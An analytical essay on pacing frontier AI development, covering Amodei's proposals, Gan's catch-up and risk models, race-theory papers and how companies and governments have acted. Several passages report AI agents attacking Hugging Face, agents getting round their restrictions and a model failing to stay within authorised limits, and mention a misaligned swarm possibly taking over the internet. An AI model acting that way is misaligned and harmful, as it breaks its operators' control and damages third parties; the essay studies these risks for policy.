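The best-known plan for pacing comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second is his alarm at the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

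Pacing, as he uses the word, does not mean halting training or technical progress. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders check that they have. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
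3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step deals with competition among the leading country's own companies, which Parrack's budget leaves out. Amodei estimates that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If one company alone moved 71 per cent of its research compute to safety, it would soon fall behind an American competitor. Amodei warns that some useful agreements between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the support he wants is an exemption from antitrust law.

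Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei predicts that those projects would take the alignment risks American companies avoid, and could dominate democracies militarily if they survived those risks. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also warns that China might see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it is too late.

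Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so by his own reasoning the United States could gain a year at most by slowing down alone, and perhaps only six months. He expects coordinated pacing to preserve the American lead, which suggests that he is relying on more than the current lead.

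One step is to lengthen the lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote access, and better protection of model weights, and that he believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends extending the lead to gain time for managing risks. The New Indian Express describes a tension between slowing down and widening the lead. The United States could do both by restricting China's chip supply while limiting its own research, but measures that take three to five years cannot provide much extra time to deal with a danger that Amodei thinks could arrive within one.

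By November, Amodei (2026) had proposed more specific measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with legislation that includes risk assessments, independent testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period that exempts safety work, and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

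These measures would slow progress by very different amounts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate their effects:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities generally |

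The first estimate generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland stresses the uncertainty. In the model, the training delay achieves so little because research continues during the wait. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that effect.

Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, which is also Parrack's example of pacing. Under the square-root rule, halving research compute slows research by only 29 per cent, and halving research speed requires removing three-quarters of the chips. Caps are therefore a good way to free chips for safety, but they have to be severe to gain much time. Lifland thinks the safety work needs many years, far more than the American lead allows.

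### Which safety tasks the money reaches

A compute lead is most useful for making a country's own models safe. Extra chips, longer tests and fewer rushed training runs all help, provided that the country's companies slow down together.

A country can use its extra compute to help defenders counter the misuse of capabilities that have already spread. Better security also keeps the country's own closed models from spreading those capabilities further, but it doesn't stop open-weight models from doing so.

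The lead helps much less with unsafe models built in other countries. Foreign laboratories that depend on copying may progress more slowly if the leader delays its releases, and they may adopt safety methods that it publishes, but neither the delays nor the published methods give them a reason to test their models properly. After an accident abroad, spare chips may help investigators trace what the AI agents did, but the country where the accident happened would still have to handle the rest of the response.

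## How long can the leader slow down while a rival keeps going?

Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, which suggests that a country six months ahead could stop for about six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November, the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan (2026) models what happens when a leader stops and its rival doesn't. He argues that the leader could stop for longer than its lead, because a follower makes much of its progress by copying, and a leader that has stopped gives it less and less to copy.

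Gan models a future "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader completes it in 18 months. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute, the same rule that fits Parrack's estimate. Better models also make research more productive, reaching a tenfold increase by the end of the period. Progress therefore accelerates, so the leader needs about 15 months to make the first half of the progress and only 3 to make the second half.

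### From a lead to a catch-up time

The follower advances through its own research at a speed *a*. It also gains from diffusion, the flow of ideas, methods and model abilities from the leader to followers by publication, imitation or theft. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G*, the follower advances at a total speed of *a* + *δG*.

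When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed. If *a* stays constant, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time, the number of months the follower needs to draw level:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG/a

Here u compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own research at the moment of the halt.

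The catch-up time can then be compared with the capability lead, which Gan calls the raw lead. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, both countries were moving at a + δG, and the follower was G/(a + δG) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

With no diffusion, the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead allows a six-month halt. The ratio rises with u and reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, that is, when diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress. A six-month lead then allows a twelve-month halt.

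The table shows this case with a starting gap of 100 units. The follower would cover that distance in six months if it kept its original speed of 16.7 units a month.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

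The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. Closing the rest takes another six months because by then the follower relies mostly on its own research, which is slow.

Gan took both the lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group published in August 2026. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then worked out how much diffusion would make those two numbers consistent. In his full model, where research accelerates, diffusion would have to supply 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress and close 10.6 per cent of the gap each month.

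The lead is better supported by evidence than the catch-up time. Epoch AI measured an average lead of seven months, and thezvi estimates in *On Kimi K3* that the Chinese model Kimi K3 is at least four months behind the closed frontier, and probably six. But even small errors in the lead change the diffusion share substantially. With the catch-up time fixed at twelve months, the simple formula gives a share of 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

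### If the follower has more compute

The twelve-month figure also depends on the follower being very weak at its own research. Gan considers a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind and gains nothing from diffusion. This follower would catch up in 4.4 months.

A follower that starts with as many chips as the leader has now would need about 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because the leader had fewer chips at the time. The follower's stock would also keep growing, and its research capacity during the catch-up would average about 35 per cent more than the leader's did while making the same progress (6 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 4.4). With half the leader's compute, the follower would need exactly six months.

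The follower in Gan's main case is far weaker than either of these. At the same level of capability, its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed, which under the square-root rule is what a country would achieve with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. China has much more than that. Parrack's national ratio of nine to one would put China's own research at a third of the American speed, and his ratio of 3.5 to one between single laboratories would put it at about 53 per cent.

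Gan also runs cases with stronger followers, keeping each of them six months behind and moving at the same initial speed:

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main case) | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months |

China would catch up in 7.6 to 9.1 months based on Parrack's national ratio, or 6 to 7.6 months based on his laboratory ratio. Twelve months could still be right if Chinese laboratories get less out of each chip or use a smaller share of their chips for research. But the compute figures suggest that a halt could last only a little longer than the lead.

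### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down can keep its place for much longer than one that stops. If it advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ, where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. Copying can bring the follower close to the leader but not past it, so if *v* is at least as large as *a*, the gap never reaches zero and the follower never overtakes. If *v* is smaller than *a*, the leader will eventually lose its place unless it completes the takeoff period first.

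Slowing down still uses up some of the leader's time. In the example with 100 units, a leader that halved its speed to 8.3 units a month would stay ahead indefinitely, but the gap would shrink towards 37 units and the catch-up time towards 6.8 months. If the leader later had to stop, it would have little more than half the time it began with before the rival caught up.

Gan calculates the smallest share of compute that the leader must spend on capability research. At full speed, the leader spends 50 per cent. To match a follower whose research is 13.1 per cent as fast, it needs 1.7 per cent (0.131 squared) of that amount, or about 0.86 per cent of its total compute. In one case below this minimum, the leader spends 0.5 per cent on capability research and 25 per cent on safety, and the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

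The minimum is so low only because Gan's follower is so weak. If the follower had a ninth of the leader's compute and used it equally well, the leader would need to keep 5.6 per cent of its compute on research. If the gap in compute matched Parrack's laboratory ratio, the leader would need to keep 14 per cent. Keeping 14 per cent would still free nearly three-quarters of its research chips, much as in Parrack's budget. But a leader that stays near the minimum for long has almost no catch-up time left, so it would have to notice at once if the follower sped up.

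The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. In Gan's full model, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate of diffusion, which Gan uses to represent better protection of research secrets, raises this to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which Gan uses to represent limits on chips, raises it to 13.5 months.

Which measure works better depends on how much the follower copies. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10 per cent cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is instead eight months, chip controls would be more useful, because the same cut in own research still adds 0.6 months while the cut in diffusion adds only about 0.2.

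### Does pausing alone make the world safer?

Staying ahead is no use if the pause does not reduce the danger. In Gan's model, danger comes from using powerful systems and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger for every later model. If the leader spends its normal 5 per cent of compute on safety research for a year, later danger falls to about 36 per cent of what it would have been without that research. During a pause, the leader can move its research chips to safety as well. In Gan's formulas, this makes safety research about 2.2 times as productive, so a year of it cuts later danger to about 11 per cent of what it would have been.

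In this scenario, a single country developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic failure or loss of control. Three-quarters of that risk arises in the second half of development, which takes only three months at full speed.

If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe anywhere is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses for twelve months and spends the time on safety, it falls to 29 per cent. If both countries pause for twelve months, it falls to 27 per cent. The follower's pause therefore lowers the probability by only two more percentage points, although a mutual pause could safely last longer than twelve months.

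The pause cuts the total risk from 80 to 29 per cent. Most of that benefit comes from the leader's own systems, whose share of the total falls from 67 percentage points to 19. The benefit also depends on how the leader uses its chips. If it halts for a year and gives all its compute to customers, the risk is still 71 per cent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which uses a different model of competing states, also finds conditions in which the frontrunner's best choice is to pause while its rival races. For this to hold, the frontrunner must fear a catastrophe and be likely to win anyway.

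Gan's figures of 80, 29 and 27 per cent all assume that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one completes the takeoff period. He acknowledges that this is an assumption, not a result, and suggests that the winner might make some kind of defensive intervention. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper (Gan, 2026), suggests that the danger from a developer's own AI might end at that point because its most advanced AI, if still under control, can help to align its successors.

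That reason does not apply to the rival's AI. To end that danger too, the winner would have to stop the rival's programme or protect everyone from whatever it produced. The figure of 29 per cent therefore depends on the leader eventually being able to keep other countries' models from causing a disaster, which is the task a compute lead seems least suited to.

Without this assumption the results are much worse. The table compares what the leader can do while the follower races.

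| What the leader does | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if the follower also runs to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with research chips moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps full research speed but spends 25% of compute on safety | 57% | 99% |
| Spends 5% on research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
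| Spends 0.85% on research and 25% on safety throughout | 67% | 67% |
| Obeys a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older AI models in its research | 87% | 97% |

If the follower completes its programme, the twelve-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. The pause makes the leader's systems safer, but the follower still goes through the whole dangerous period, learning about safety at half the leader's normal rate. A mutual pause would also leave the risk high, at 79 per cent even if it lasted two years.

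In this version, the follower's knowledge of safety affects the risk more than the pause itself does. With the twelve-month unilateral pause, the risk would be 62 per cent if the follower's safety research progressed at the leader's normal rate. It would be 47 per cent if the follower kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. Without the pause, sharing helps little because a racing leader has much less to share, and the risk stays at 94 per cent.

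### Rules that slow the leader late

If the first arrival ends the danger, two of the rules in the table make the world more dangerous than an open race would. One slows development just enough to keep each month's risk below a limit. The other allows companies to use AI in their research only if the model is at least several months old. Without a foreign rival, the monthly limit reduces the leading country's risk from 75 per cent to 65 per cent, and the age rule reduces it to 68 per cent. With the follower racing, the monthly limit raises the global risk from 80 per cent to 97 per cent, and the age rule raises it to 87 per cent.

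Both rules delay the leader mostly late in the takeoff period, so it spends longer at the most dangerous levels of capability. This gives the follower time to catch up with systems that are about as powerful but less safe. The follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the rule on older models. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly and does better, but it can also be too strict. When the leader cuts research from 5 per cent of its compute to 0.85 per cent, global risk rises from 41 to 67 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the follower.

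This is awkward for the AI Futures Project, which proposed versions of both rules and prefers to slow down late, when AI systems are more dangerous but also more helpful with safety research. But its risk limit would be more flexible than Gan's, because the project would relax it if China accelerated. The project also accepts that spending more time at lower capability may be better while models are easy to steal or copy.

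The ranking changes again if the follower runs to completion. The ceiling then makes no visible difference, the rule on older models helps slightly, and the slowest policy in the table does best, at 67 per cent. A very slow leader gives the follower more time to do its own safety research and less to copy. Gan's warning about domestic rules therefore depends on the same assumption as his encouraging result about pauses.

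### How far to trust the numbers

The percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project says its team spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals. It was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and it offered the 18 months and the 75 per cent only as an example.

The value of pausing depends considerably on the inputs. With a takeoff period of 36 months, Gan finds that the best unilateral pause leaves a risk of 49 per cent instead of 29. If the risk from a single country racing is 25 per cent instead of 75, a race between two countries carries a risk of 28 per cent, so a pause has much less risk to remove.

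The follower in these simulations also never reacts when the leader stops, whether by buying more chips, spying harder or becoming more cautious. The leader keeps adding chips during the pause, although in reality companies barred from training new models might buy fewer. The leading country also acts as a single developer. In his companion paper, Gan finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its competitors slow down only partly.

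The paper is also a recent preprint by a single author. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output. The formula for catch-up time is simple enough to verify by hand. The catastrophe figures depend on more assumptions and deserve much less weight, though the comparisons between policies may hold even if some inputs are wrong.

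### Would everyone slow down together?

Some people draw a more hopeful conclusion from diffusion. If Chinese laboratories advance mainly by copying American ones, the United States might be able to slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. mtslive suggests this in *America First*, a newsletter essay, but describes it as speculation. The essay points out a tension between two common claims, that China will overtake the United States if the United States slows down, and that Chinese progress comes from borrowing American work. The AI Futures Project argues more narrowly that a domestic slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

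Gan's model partly supports this view. In the example with 100 units, the follower's speed falls by a third within three months of the leader's halt and by more than half within six. But it never falls below the speed of the follower's own research, which increases as the follower gains chips. Only a follower with no research of its own would stay behind forever. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly Chinese laboratories could advance alone.

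Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping both practices, claims that Chinese AI companies have stayed close through loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax in February of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. That could well be enough data to be useful. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (small pieces of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. It guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

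Several people who train models think outsiders exaggerate the importance of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Beren (2026) draws on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation, and argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that copied answers mainly give a model a good start. In Beren's view, the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek showed that it could train a reasoning model this way without first giving it any examples of reasoning, though less efficiently.

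Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also thinks distillation is becoming less important. He says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been used in training Kimi K3. The head of Arena, which runs a widely watched leaderboard, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would set Chinese labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies that have their own data.

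These arguments cover only distillation, one part of diffusion. Chinese laboratories would still pick up American ideas in other ways. Epoch AI notes that several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But American laboratories also use techniques that Chinese ones pioneered, as mtslive acknowledges. Together with the compute ratios, this evidence makes a diffusion share of 81 per cent look too high. Slowing the United States would probably slow China noticeably, but it is unlikely to hold China back for long.

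Better data could narrow the range of estimates. mtslive suggests measuring how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. A laboratory could estimate the part due to distillation by training the same model with and without outputs from American models. This comparison would not measure what the laboratory's researchers had learned from American ideas.

Events in 2026 may provide a broader test of how much Chinese progress depends on American models. American companies began hiding their models' reasoning, and OpenAI paused training and shelved a release. If the dependence is heavy, Chinese scores on Epoch AI's index should rise more slowly once the models already in training have come out. If scores keep rising at the old rate, China's own research must matter more than Gan assumes.

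The November rule on rented chips complicates the comparison because it would slow Chinese laboratories for a different reason. Researchers could account for this by comparing companies that own their chips with companies that rent them, or by comparing progress in different subjects. Gan's equation implies that diffusion is fastest where the gap is widest. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead and copied answers would be especially useful. If diffusion is as strong as Gan assumes, Chinese models should be catching up unusually quickly in subjects like this and slow down most there when American progress stalls.

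## Does being ahead make developers and governments more careful?

Parrack and Gan calculate what a leading country could do if it chose to use its lead to improve safety. Economists and political scientists have modeled races to work out whether a leader would make that choice.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster leaves everyone with 0, so when e = 1, losing is as bad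 as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth almost s − Δ. Cutting corners pays if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake. It has no reason to choose a lower one, because it would lose the prize in a disaster. If the gap is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

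If complete safety would delay the leader by a year, a seven-month lead is a gap of 7/12, or 0.58. The table shows the probability that the winner avoids a disaster.

| Lead over the nearest competitor | Losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 2 months | 17% | 33% |
| 7 months | 58% | 100% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% |

In this model, a lead improves safety, but only a lead over the nearest competitor counts. The probability of avoiding disaster is 58 per cent with a seven-month lead, which is Epoch AI's average gap between American and Chinese models. But Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and with a two-month gap between them the probability falls to 17 per cent. American companies would be as careful as the national lead allows only if they minded losing to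 each other less than a third as much as losing to China.

Large leads are also rarer when there are more competitors. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, the average gap between the best two is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that each team chooses a safety level and cannot change it as the race develops. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, points out that the model also assumes a disaster would hurt every team equally. A company that expected to suffer more than its competitors from its own accidents would have an extra reason to be careful.

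### When the follower gambles

A longer lead can also make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) analyses two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state's technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so the follower may catch up. In every period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most capable version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

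The effect of a lead depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the follower is. If hostility is moderate, or if the follower has little chance of winning even by taking risks, it doesn't take them, and a clear lead is safer than a close race. If hostility is high and the follower could win by taking risks, it will take them. The leader may take more risks in response, partly to finish before the follower can deploy an unsafe system. In this case, the danger falls if the follower catches up.

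The most dangerous lead between hostile states is therefore one that leaves the follower behind but still able to win. The model doesn't measure leads in months, so it can't show whether China is in this position. Chinese laboratories usually match American models within a year and tend to release their own quickly, which suggests that they are at least close enough to be tempted to be less careful. Extending the American lead from seven months to nine might only strengthen that temptation, while a lead of several years would be more likely to remove it.

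Safety research has a similar complication, because it can raise the risk of disaster before lowering it. Suppose both states use a version of the technology with a 5 per cent chance of disaster and avoid a more powerful one with a 20 per cent chance. If research cuts the second figure to 10 per cent, a state may decide that the powerful version is now worth using, which doubles the risk from 5 to 10 per cent. Further research would eventually bring the powerful version's risk below 5 per cent. Stafford and colleagues find that this turning point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states are more willing to use the powerful version in the first place.

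In the model, greater enmity never reduces the danger. A leader may therefore gain more safety by lowering its rival's fear of losing than by adding a few months to its lead.

### One country, several competitors

Several models published in 2026 study companies instead of states. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm advances beyond what can be managed with that knowledge, both firms risk a common disaster, and the risk grows the further it goes past that point.

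The firms race when the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and their current profits are low. They pace themselves when these are high, probably because they have more to lose and less time to wait. In between, both racing and pacing can be stable, so similar firms could end up doing either, depending on what they expect of each other.

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. This is a practical problem because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the others will stop first.

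Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is especially useful here because its model has no foreign rival. Three laboratories go through the same dangerous takeoff period that Gan uses in his model of pausing. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one destroys the value of all three.

Each laboratory has to decide how much safer a month's delay must make the world before it is worth accepting. Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time. The reduction a racing laboratory requires is

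Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later income, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The first term is 0.75 per cent and the second is 7.5 per cent, so a laboratory accepts the delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 per cent. If a rule bound all three laboratories, a cut of 0.25 per cent would be enough.

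The difference is so large partly because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. A laboratory that slowed down alone would also fall behind the others, whereas a common rule would delay them all and leave their odds of winning unchanged.

| Arrangement | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
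| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one laboratory reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If one of the three cut the share of its compute used for research to 0.06 per cent, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one under the common rule.

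These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore provides no independent evidence of how strong the contest is. The benefit of a common rule also shrinks if AI is less dangerous. If racing carried a 25 per cent risk, the rule would cut it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

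A foreign rival would limit how far the companies could slow down together. The top of Amodei's range for the American lead is 12 months. The best common rule that delays the industry by no more than that leaves a risk of 47 per cent, which is still far below 75 per cent, but the companies would get this benefit only if something bound them all to the rule.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Even if it raised the share of compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories in the model would respond by racing harder, raising the share used for research from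 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the same increase in safety work came with a common rule.

Publishing every new finding immediately would also remove the incentive to race, because no laboratory could get ahead. But foreign laboratories could read the findings too, so the leading country would give up much of its lead in order to slow its own companies down.

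Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts it towards speed. All these models of companies raise the same problem for the slack argument, which is that China's distance from the frontier gives an American company little reason to slow down if another American company is close behind. The country can use its lead only when the government, or an agreement the companies can verify, makes them slow down together.

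### What companies have done

Anthropic's February 2026 policy explicitly links pausing to being ahead. It dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This partly supports the slack argument, since the company is in effect claiming it would be more willing to stop if it were ahead. But an American competitor can prevent such a lead just as a Chinese one can. If the best American laboratories stay within a few months of one another, the company will rarely have that lead, however many chips the United States has.

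OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, followed incidents involving its own agents. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it again paused training of its most capable models after further incidents in which agents got round their restrictions. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

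OpenAI made these decisions after accidents or bad test results, not after its lead grew, and it had close competitors at the time. Anthropic also lacked a commanding lead when it delayed training for six weeks in November. Fear of a disaster can evidently outweigh competition for a while. If the accidents convinced the companies that the risk was higher than they had thought, this fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that firms are more likely to pace themselves when the risk is high.

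But a company can accept a delay of a few weeks much more easily than the year or more that Amodei has in mind. The pauses also came after the damage, so they are weak evidence that companies will slow down in time to prevent damage.

A more direct test would be to check whether companies give safety a larger share of their compute when they are further ahead. The 5 per cent share in Gan's models is an assumption, so it is not evidence on this question.

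### What governments have done

The United States has had far more AI compute than China throughout President Trump's second term, yet its leaders have mostly used the competition as a reason to regulate less. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how Trump first rescinded an order from President Biden that required basic safety reporting from AI companies. His administration then published an AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers to innovation.

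Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese-controlled AI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment". The argument has some support in both parties. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America were behind China on AI, it would fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically.

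Confidence in the lead did not change this position. In September 2026, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both remarks and list his administration among the critics who say regulation would mean losing ground to competitors. A government that wants to protect its lead can have a reason to hurry, however large that lead is.

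China has been more willing to delay its companies' products, despite being behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes rules in force since 2023 that require security assessments before many generative AI services can launch. Regulators held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, although most leading models later cleared the process within weeks.

This doesn't make China the more careful country overall. Its rules also enforce political censorship, and to help its industry, Beijing dropped a plan for blanket licensing. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Still, the comparison suggests that a government's political aims affect its caution at least as much as its position in the race does.

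### "Win first, regulate later"

Abiri, a law professor, calls the American approach the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want to put off safety rules until the country's lead is too secure for rivals to overcome. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead will last, safety rules slow development enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

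Abiri doubts that the lead will last. On a popular leaderboard, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 to 1.7 per cent between January 2024 and February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. However, American models were still months ahead in 2026, and the gap may have been growing. Some of the convergence he describes probably occurred because models were approaching full marks on older tests.

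But a leader that must keep advancing to stay ahead cannot stop and rely on its lead. Arbel and Tokson contrast AI models, whose methods competitors soon copy, with stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines. Leads in those technologies have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

The American lead in chips is more like the lead in lithography, on which it partly depends. But it gives little reason to deregulate either, because it comes from manufacturing and export controls, and a country could adopt stricter safety rules without losing it.

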